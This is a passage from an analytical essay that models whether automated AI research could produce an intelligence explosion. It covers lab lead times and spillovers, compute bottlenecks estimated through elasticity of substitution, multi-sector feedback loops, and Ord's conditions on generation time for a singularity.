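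These short lags are evidence of leaked ideas only if the follower would have progressed more slowly on its own. Two sealed projects with the same growth equation also stay the same number of months apart, so a steady lag is compatible with s = 0.

Suppose the leader's capability grows at the rate g and owes nothing to the follower. The follower has capability F, would grow at the rate h on its own, and also gains from the leader's capability L:

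dF/dt = h(F + sL)

If h is less than g, the ratio F/L settles at a constant level R, at which both grow at the rate g. Dividing the equation by F gives g = h(1 + s/R), and so

s = R(g/h - 1)

If g is 100 per cent a year, a four-month lag means that the follower is about 72 per cent as capable as the leader. The value of s is 0 if the follower would have grown just as fast without help, 0.24 if it would have grown three-quarters as fast, and 0.72 if half as fast. The lag is consistent with all three values, so estimating s also requires knowing how fast the follower would have grown alone.

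According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. Chinese developers can rent computers abroad, and the national shares don't show what each company has. Still, they probably couldn't match the American leaders' pace with so much less computing power without learning from them. They can read published research, hire people who know how the leaders work, and train their own models on answers from the leaders' models. So s is probably well above zero, perhaps a few tenths. This inference is uncertain because computing power alone doesn't determine how far a developer lags. Amazon has far more of it than most developers of open models, but its lag is nearly twice Kimi's.

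Differences among the leading developers are smaller still. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to about 8 points, so Google's 3-point gap put it about six weeks behind. Google's best recent model had scored only 157 in early September. A project that only repeated the leaders' work couldn't have caught up so fast, though Google may have had Gemini 4 Argon for some time before releasing it. Anthropic then moved ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174.

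On this evidence, Hanson describes the present better than Yudkowsky does. Several companies are improving at similar speeds, the leaders are weeks apart, and firms with far fewer resources follow within months. For now, the growth equation applies better to the whole field than to any one company. But the evidence comes from years in which people did most of the research, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once they no longer do.

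### If companies keep their best models

All these lags are between publicly available models. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that seems four months behind is actually seven months behind. The longer lag is the relevant one for recursive self-improvement, because the company uses the internal model to develop its successor.

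Keeping an AI model private would also reduce s, because competitors couldn't study its answers or train on them. If AI systems replaced human researchers, fewer people would carry secrets between companies. The spillover could shrink just as the exponent rose, which would make the growth model's threshold harder to meet.

There has been one partial trial. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the downloadable GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. They work for Anthropic, GLM's competitor, but the cyber scores in Mantell and Stewart roughly agree with their report, at 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview. So restricting access did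 not produce a long lead. Anthropic had publicized what the model could do, though, and Bostrom observes that showing something to be feasible encourages others to build it, so a company that kept quiet would give its rivals less help.

Christiano argues that small groups usually sell their technology, since it is more useful the more widely they deploy it, and a company that stops selling loses the income that pays for its computers. Grace expects that projects will find it easy to choose between selling their technology and keeping it to themselves, because one will be obviously better in the circumstances. In her example, a lone inventor of writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of taking over the world. Selling also spreads the capability to many owners. If thousands of organizations each ran an AI for their own purposes, it could do more valuable work than all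 of humanity and still give no single group control.

The lead a project needs to become the single winner depends on the shape of the takeoff. Bostrom imagines a year-long takeoff, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to a superintelligence far beyond people. A project with a six-month lead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. With a three-month lead, it finishes just as the rival reaches the crossover, and with a six-week lead, it finishes when the rival is halfway through the final stage. On that timetable, the leads of 2026 are close to the line between a single winner and several. They are also short by historical standards. For six strategic technologies of the Cold War, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, Bostrom puts the lag between the first country and the second at one to 60 months.

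If growth speeds up, the same lag in months can become a much bigger gap in capability. If capability grows at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously, a leader with a four-month lead is 1.4 times as capable as its follower. At 1,000 per cent a year, the same lead makes it 28 times as capable. To keep the ratio at 1.4, followers would have to cut the lag to about 12 days. They might manage that if their own AI systems did the copying, but not if they still had to wait for a paper, a product release or a new employee.

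## Inputs that better software does not supply

A company whose AI systems do all its research still needs computers to test their ideas on, an input that the condition r > 1 leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. More efficient software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but it adds neither chips nor people to do the work that AI can't yet do. Whether progress stalls for lack of these inputs depends on how well abundant AI labour can replace them.

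### When a fixed input sets a limit

Suppose a research project takes six months of thinking and then six months of computing. If AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12. Even if the thinking takes no time, the project still takes six months, so research can never go more than twice as fast. But if better thinking could make some computing unnecessary, the limit would be higher, or there might be no limit.

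Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its computing per researcher by σ per cent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With E for the computing used in experiments and L for labour, a standard formula for research effort is

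F = [½E^((σ-1)/σ) + ½L^((σ-1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ-1))

With σ = 0.5, this gives the project in the example. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is the square root of EL. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ-1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1-σ)) times E.

The table shows how many times research effort increases when labour grows and computing stays the same.

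| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to examine an objection from Epoch AI. A study of US manufacturing put σ between labour and capital at about 0.7. If the same value held in AI research, unlimited AI labour would make software progress only about six times as fast, and growth would slow again as ideas got harder to find. Estimates of σ for the wider economy imply maximum speed-ups of between about 2 and 100 times.

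Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only a factor of two. In the table, the results for σ = 0.83 and σ = 1 differ by about 1 per cent when labour doubles, but more than 40-fold when it grows a millionfold. The economic studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI systems doing research could become cleverer and faster as well. The median guess among eight AI researchers who answered a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. σ also tends to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have.

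Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, so that computing would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. This estimate rests largely on the untested judgement that a limit below about 30 is implausible. Even at σ = 0.83, the slowdown would be noticeable fairly early, since with a thousand times as much labour, research would be only a third as fast as at σ = 1. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 per cent, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training computation within a year, on existing hardware.

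### Three conditions for an explosion

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, works out how σ changes the threshold. Research effort F replaces labour in Jones's equation, giving

dA/dt = θA^(1-β) F(E, L)^λ

where θ is a constant. Labour L is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computing can run, which is proportional to A. Computing for experiments is also fixed. An explosion then requires

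- λ > β if σ is above 1, which is the familiar r > 1
- (1 - γ)λ > β if σ is exactly 1, where γ is computing's weight in research effort
- β < 0 if σ is below 1

The middle condition is the same as r > 1/(1 - γ). With equal weights (γ = 1/2), r would have to exceed 2. If γ were two-thirds, roughly computing's share of OpenAI's research spending, r would have to exceed 3. That is well above the central estimates for AI.

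When σ is below 1, effort has a limit, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of people could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

Software can still improve a great deal when effort is limited. Suppose that AI supplies all the labour, σ is 0.83, and r is 3, with λ = 1 and equal weights. The growth rate rises to a peak a third above its starting value when software is 32 times as efficient as at the start. It returns to its starting value when software is about 1,400 times as efficient, and continues to fall after that. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

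### What the companies' spending implies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies responded as computing became cheaper. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimize their costs, then

ln(computing per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence, labour and computing are strong substitutes.

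Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The experimental input is then the number of such frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research computing divided by the computing used in its main training runs. The estimated σ is -0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour and experiments are perfect complements.

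A simplified example shows how the same spending can imply that σ is either 2 or 0. Suppose that wages stay the same, the price of computing halves, and companies use four times as much computing per researcher. They have responded strongly to the lower price, so σ is 2. Now suppose that the largest training runs also became four times as big. A frontier experiment then needs four times as much computing at half the price, so it costs twice as much as before. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

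Whitfill and Wu don't settle which version is right. They have better data for the first version. But if that version were correct, the estimate shouldn't have changed when they accounted for the size of training runs, and it changed drastically. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because it is unclear whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow.

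The data are too weak to support much confidence in either version. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. An estimate for OpenAI in the same year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, implies that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, rather than a third as much. The two figures may count different things as research. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but such a large disagreement gives little reason to believe that the ratio was constant.

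One check on the first version is a partial exception to Whitfill and Wu's report that their results were qualitatively similar in every check they tried. When they calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell to 0.89. A value below 1 implies a limit, though the evidence for one here is not statistically clear. With equal weights, the limit would be more than 300 times the starting effort.

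Forethought offers a historical argument against the second version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI computing, so the world could run fewer and fewer frontier experiments. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against perfect complements, under which more researchers could not have made up for fewer experiments, but weaker evidence against a σ of, say, 0.7.

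Better software could also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. If doubling A lets a company run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double and so does F. The threshold is then r > 1 for every value of σ, even though the number of chips is fixed. This holds only if experiments at the old level of capability stay useful. If each improvement in software also raises the capability at which researchers need to test their ideas, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

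A company might still get around the problem by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, the company could run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. A single gain of this kind would only raise the limit, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones to sustain an explosion.

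Randomized experiments like those Ho and Whitfill recommend could measure σ, but they would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper methods. Companies could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The managers' answers would have to be very precise, because in the first table doubling labour alone raises effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2. Asking about a tenfold increase would distinguish the two cases better, but managers would know less about the answer.

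### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

Whitfill and Wu's conditions assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli asks whether an explosion could happen while some research tasks still need people. His model separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability, here written α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. (Elsewhere, capability is the single number A.) Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. Multiplying efficiency by the fixed stock of computing gives X, the AI labour supply, measured in equivalent human researchers.

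The tasks are complements, so σ is below 1, but it now measures how easily one research task replaces another. With σ = 0.5 and L human researchers, research output is

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 - α)²/L)

as long as people do only the tasks that AI can't. If AI labour is scarce relative to the tasks it can do, people help with those too, and output is simply L + X. The table takes the human workforce as 1 and shows how output depends on both kinds of progress.

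| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | X unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | unlimited |

If only efficiency improves, output rises towards a limit. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, people have a tenth as many tasks left and can put ten times as many researchers on each, so research goes at most 100 times as fast. The tasks that don't get faster come to determine the overall speed, which economists call a Baumol effect.

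If only capability improves, the change in output can be read down a column of the table. With X = 10, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 100 per cent adds almost nothing, because the same computing, and so the same labour, is spread over more tasks. Efficiency has the same role as population growth in Jones's model of the economy, since it increases the number of researchers.

To show that both kinds of progress must be fast enough, Tadepalli links them to the level of technology, A. When A rises by 1 per cent, efficiency rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ per cent. Output R then has two upper bounds:

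- L + X, which grows no faster than A^η
- L/(1 - α)^(1/(1-σ)), the output with unlimited AI labour, which grows as A^(μ/(1-σ))

Technology's growth rate is δR^λ/A^β. It can keep rising only if R^λ grows faster than A^β, which is impossible if either bound on R rises too slowly. Dividing by β gives two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 - σ)β) > 1

These conditions are also sufficient. In the long run, R stays within a constant factor of whichever bound is lower, so if both bounds grow fast enough, R does too. The growth rate then rises as a power of A, which produces a singularity. High returns of one kind therefore can't make up for returns of the other kind that are too low.

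### Tadepalli's estimates

Both returns compare a rate of progress with the growth of research effort. Tadepalli measures effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52).

Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that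 still needs people. His estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

He drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges of his inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of the draws. He says the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws only reflect how widely the published evidence varies.

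The estimate of efficiency growth therefore matters most. Learning its true value would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did.

Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates: 3.2-fold, 2.7-fold, 2.5-fold and 1.1-fold a year. The highest, which gets half the weight, comes from the falling cost of using open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Only this estimate measures the cost of running AI systems, but it covers few models and a short period. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Efficiency returns would be about 1.26 without the lowest estimate and about 0.1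 if it were the only one used. The lowest estimate may be more relevant when hardware is fixed, because companies could no longer gain from algorithms that work better as training runs grow.

The capability estimate depends on a long extrapolation. Tadepalli assumes that the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length. He fits this curve to 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours, but research projects can last for months. Capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.4 if he fitted the curve to tasks above one hour instead, or if he set σ to zero, which makes the tasks perfect complements. Making both changes would reduce returns to about 0.5.

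Three other assumptions limit what the 49 per cent can mean:

- The model leaves out computing for experiments, so it cannot show whether the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied would stop an explosion. If that bottleneck is severe, 49 per cent is too high.
- Some tasks always need people. With full automation, the capability condition would drop out, leaving only the requirement that efficiency returns exceed 1.
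- If AI became better than any person at a task, such as choosing what to investigate, the model would count this only as cheaper labour on that task. An explosion driven by superhuman judgement about research is therefore outside it.

Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. In his model, holding efficiency returns at or below 1 prevents an explosion however fast capability improves. At his central estimate, returns would have to fall by only about 6 per cent, but the interval is so wide that the necessary reduction could be anywhere from zero to more than half.

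### When the other inputs grow too

Over a longer period, better AI could help to design better chips, and revenue from AI could pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in each research sector can make the others more productive and higher output funds more research. Whether growth becomes explosive then depends on whether these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

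Two sectors are enough to show how this works. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and B the amount of computing that chip technology makes available, so that the number of AI researchers is proportional to AB. Let the same researchers work on both problems, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 in each sector. Then

dA/dt = A^0.2 (AB)^0.5 = A^0.7 B^0.5

dB/dt = B^0.2 (AB)^0.5 = A^0.5 B^0.7

If chips stop improving, software has a feedback exponent of 0.7, and its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year to 40 per cent after five years. The same happens to chips if software stops improving. But if both improve together from A = B = 1, each follows dA/dt = A^1.2 and reaches a singularity after five years.

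The feedback matrix lists these exponents:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves faster by | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Chips improve faster by | 0.5% | 0.7% |

When both technologies are 1 per cent better, both improve 1.2 per cent faster. The number 1.2 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and growth accelerates without end if that eigenvalue is above 1. When there is only one sector, the corresponding number is p.

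If the sectors help each other unequally, we can find the eigenvalue from the mix of improvements that speeds up progress in each sector by the same multiple of its improvement. Suppose each sector helps itself with an exponent of 0.7, chips help software with 0.9, and software helps chips with 0.4. If software improves by 3 per cent and chips by 2 per cent, software progress speeds up by 3.9 per cent and chip progress by 2.6 per cent. Both speed-ups are 1.3 times the original improvements, so the eigenvalue is 1.3. If software didn't help chips at all, there would be no loop between them, and the eigenvalue would be 0.7 however much chips helped software.

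Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a simpler rule, which is to add up the values of r for the loops involved. In the first example, r is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, in each sector, and the total is 1.25. The rule is exact there because both technologies multiply the same research workforce. When neither sector can explode alone, the eigenvalue is above 1 if

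(β_A - λ)(β_B - λ) < λ²

which rearranges to λ/β_A + λ/β_B > 1.

Forethought estimates that r is about 4 for chip technology, much higher than for software, though the estimate involves several rough adjustments and some experts think present chip designs are nearing their limits. It expects r to be above 1 for chip production, because doubling the number of robots could double the rate at which they build more, and the extra robots would probably also help to improve the designs. It guesses that software alone has about a 50 per cent chance of producing acceleration, software and chip technology together 75 per cent, and all three loops 90 per cent. These chances leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

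Money adds further loops. As Cunningham and colleagues set out the condition, three effects must add up to more than 1:

- the core loop, in which more capable AI improves the software behind it
- the gain in capability when higher output pays for more training computing and data
- the gain in software progress when higher output pays for more experiments and more AI researchers

A core loop of 0.8 would fizzle out alone, but adding 0.3 from the two economic effects would produce an explosion. In principle, the economic effects could cause an explosion even if better AI never improved its own software, because more output would pay for more computing, which would produce more capable AI and still more output.

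Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They find that tasks AI cannot yet do don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's capability condition.

Automating even 5 per cent of a sector's work can matter if that sector also helps software improve. If AI does 5 per cent of the work and σ is 1, doubling AI labour raises research effort in the sector by only 3.5 per cent. But suppose that software's own exponent is 0.95 and the other sector's is 0.2. If software helps that sector with an exponent of 0.05, and the sector helps software with an exponent of 1, the eigenvalue is about 1.01. Together the two sectors just cross the threshold of 1, though neither would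 do so alone.

A singularity within six years requires much stronger feedback than that. In a one-sector power law, software that initially improves threefold a year would need an exponent of about 1.15 to reach a singularity in six years. With an exponent of 1.01, it would take most of a century. The short timescale is therefore probably due more to the full automation of software research than to the 5 per cent automation elsewhere. The simulation assumes full automation, so the six years do not include the time needed to achieve it.

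There is little sign yet that AI is raising output enough to drive the economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. The loop is easier to see inside AI companies, where revenue has grown about threefold a year and pays for more chips, but investors still provide most of the money. Investors can keep funding these companies before the wider economy benefits, as long as they expect it to benefit eventually.

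The economic loop also needs AI that is useful outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, but much more slowly at work for which good data are scarce. The software loop could then speed up without bringing in the extra income to pay for chips.

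## How long each round takes, and whether growth can reach a singularity

Even with enough chips, data and money, a company's researchers have to come up with an idea, test it and train a model that uses it before they have a better AI system to help with the next idea. The equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out this delay and treats every gain in capability as speeding up the work immediately. Ord calls the time for one full round of this loop the generation time, and argues that a singularity is possible only if that time shrinks towards zero.

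### A test for singularities

Before bringing in rounds, Ord asks which growth equations have a singularity at all. Let the speed of improvement be any positive function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

At capability A the system gains f(A) units a year, so the next unit takes about 1/f(A) years. Adding up these times from the starting level A0 upwards gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

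Capability reaches a singularity at t* if this integral is finite, and otherwise stays finite at every date. For powers of A, the integral is finite only if the exponent is above 1, which is the familiar threshold.

The equation dA/dt = A log A falls just short of producing a singularity. With natural logarithms and time in years, the system takes ln 2 years, or 8.3 months, to go from any level to the square of that level. It therefore takes 8.3 months to get from 10 to 100, another 8.3 to reach 10,000, and another 8.3 to reach 100 million. Capability grows as a double exponential but stays finite at any finite time, because reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings of 8.3 months each. If the logarithm is squared, so that dA/dt = A(log A)^2, each squaring takes half as long as the last. Starting from 10, the first squaring takes 2.6 months, and capability reaches infinity after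 5.2 months.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same borderline by trying one equation after another in a computer algebra program. He added more factors, such as the logarithm of the logarithm, and got triple and then quadruple exponentials without a singularity. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 produced a singularity again.

Kurzweil prefers the A log A form. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he attributes the logarithm to a network effect and finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. That is a poor reason to choose between the equations, because a finite world would stop either kind of growth. A system that follows dA/dt = A log A from a capability of 10 passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, in under four and a half years.

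### Improvement in rounds

Feedback usually comes in steps. Ord's example is a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. People hardly notice steps that short, but a step in AI development can take months or years.

Let A_n be the capability after n rounds. The growth equation becomes

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

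If every round takes the same time, no choice of f gives a singularity. Only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. The same holds if rounds get shorter but their length never falls below some positive minimum.

The table applies this to dA/dt = A^2, starting from A = 1. During each round, A grows at a constant rate per year, equal to the value of A^2 at the start of that round.

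| Length of each round | Capability after 1 year | Passes 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| no delay | infinite | just before the end of year 1 |
| one day | 84 | 9 days after the end of year 1 |
| one month | 6.9 | after 18 months |
| one year | 2 | after 5 years |

Only the system in the top row has a singularity. But a system with daily rounds reaches a capability of a million only nine days later, and one with monthly rounds only six months later. With monthly rounds, capability is about 8,400 after 17 months, 5.9 million after 18 and almost 3 trillion after 19.

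Companies overlap their rounds, so improvements may arrive in a fairly continuous stream. This doesn't restore the singularity if each improvement still takes at least a fixed time T to feed back into research. Ord writes this case as

dA/dt = f(A at time t - T)

If T is three months, the speed of improvement over the next three months depends only on capability over the last three, which was finite. Capability is therefore still finite when those months end, and the same reasoning applies to every three-month period after that.

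Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. With yearly rounds, the system in the table grows 1,807-fold in its fifth year, which is almost 11 doublings, and doubles about twice as many times in its sixth. Its doubling time shrinks towards zero while its generation time stays at one year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero shows that growth is super-exponential, but not that it reaches a singularity.

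### Ord's theorem

Rounds may also get shorter without limit. Let T_n be the length of the nth round, and suppose every round brings some gain. Ord's theorem says that capability has a singularity exactly when both of these hold:

- the round times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... have a finite sum
- the gains in capability have an infinite sum

He calls the condition on the times the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the condition on the gains the "boundlessness condition".

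To prove this, suppose first that the times have a finite sum S and the gains have an infinite sum. For any level of capability, some round takes the system past that level, and that round ends before time S. If the times instead have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never exceeds its starting level plus that sum.

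A system can fail the condition on times while making enormous gains. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year, so the first four rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. Each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, at 25 months, it is a number with 620 digits. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds can finish in any finite period. In the first ten years, 12,366 rounds finish, and capability is still finite.

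Growth can also fail to reach a singularity because the gains shrink too quickly. If the rounds take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and each gain is half the previous one, as in the series 110, 115, 117.5, the system completes infinitely many rounds within two years but never reaches 120.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

The idea that shrinking rounds could produce a singularity is one of the oldest in the field. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years if the number of computer scientists stays constant. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists double the size of the community, the cost should halve every two years.

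His equations use c for the size of the community, counting the human one as 1, x for the computing power a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on AI researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

The constant 0.173 is ln 2 divided by four years. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. By Solomonoff's figures, the singularity comes after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if it is 0.1 and 21.5 years if it is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He did not trust the equations near the singularity, because costs had kept falling only thanks to radically new technologies such as the transistor. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years calculated for R = 0.1.

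Solomonoff's equations are continuous, without separate rounds. Ord restates the idea using rounds that each take half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's version of Moore's law. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes four years after the start.

If capability still doubles each round but every round takes two years, growth is steady, about a thousandfold in 20 years. If the rounds instead take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, but each adds only one point to capability, the singularity still comes at four years. Ord concludes that a singularity depends almost entirely on the rounds getting shorter, as long as the gain in each round doesn't shrink too quickly.

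This arithmetic is correct, but it can make large gains look less important than they are. In the Moore's law model, the rounds shrink because the computers get faster. If each round added only a fixed amount of speed, the computers of the nth round would be n times as fast as the first ones. The rounds would take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their total would be infinite. If the nth computers were instead n^2 times as fast, all the rounds together would take 3.3 years.

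Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had found this difference in a continuous model. He let computers produce knowledge W at a rate equal to their total power V, so each new unit of knowledge takes time 1/V. If V is proportional to W, growth is exponential. If each computer's power and the number of computers both rise in proportion to W, then V is proportional to W^2 and growth reaches a singularity, which surprised him. In Ord's account, a singularity requires the speed of the nth generation to grow slightly faster than n log n, n log n log log n and every longer product of that kind. How much faster each generation works still matters because the length of the next round depends on it.

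### What a shortest possible round does

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI differ in length. Developing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the methods for a model's main training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that organizes its work, in seconds. But the short loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

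Suppose each round raises capability by half. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. If rounds can get arbitrarily short, capability reaches a singularity after five years. If no round can take less than a month, growth accelerates for 12 rounds, which take 56 months and raise capability 130-fold. After that, capability grows by a steady 50 per cent a month, or 130-fold a year. Under the same minimum, a ceiling at a billion times the starting level would be reached after about eight years.

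These are the accelerating phase, the fast exponential and the plateau that Ord considers plausible. The length of the middle phase depends heavily on how short rounds can get. If they could shrink to a week, capability would have risen about 1,500-fold by the time they stopped getting shorter, and would reach a billion less than eight months later. That is only about half a year after the model without a limit reaches its singularity.

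### Training runs

Developers cannot use most improvements in training methods until they train a new model. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, estimated that a leading model takes about three months to train and that the gap between leading models is one to two years. Training runs had not been getting shorter. In July 2025, Emberson and Edelman, whom Chan and colleagues cite, predicted that the longest runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

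Forethought estimates very roughly that, without retraining, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to p = 1.2 in the power law. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company must also halve its training time. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing, rather than to train a better model. The pace then doubles after six doublings of software, p falls to about 1.17, and the wait for the singularity grows by 20 per cent. In a very explosive case, where one doubling of software doubles the pace, retraining would double the wait.

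A second model in the note gives much longer delays. It starts when AI has just taken over all the research, and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach its singularity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
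| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The two models differ because one assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while the other assumes that runs are still at full length when automation arrives. The rising share of research done by AI suggests that automation is gradual, which would make the first model's smaller delay more realistic.

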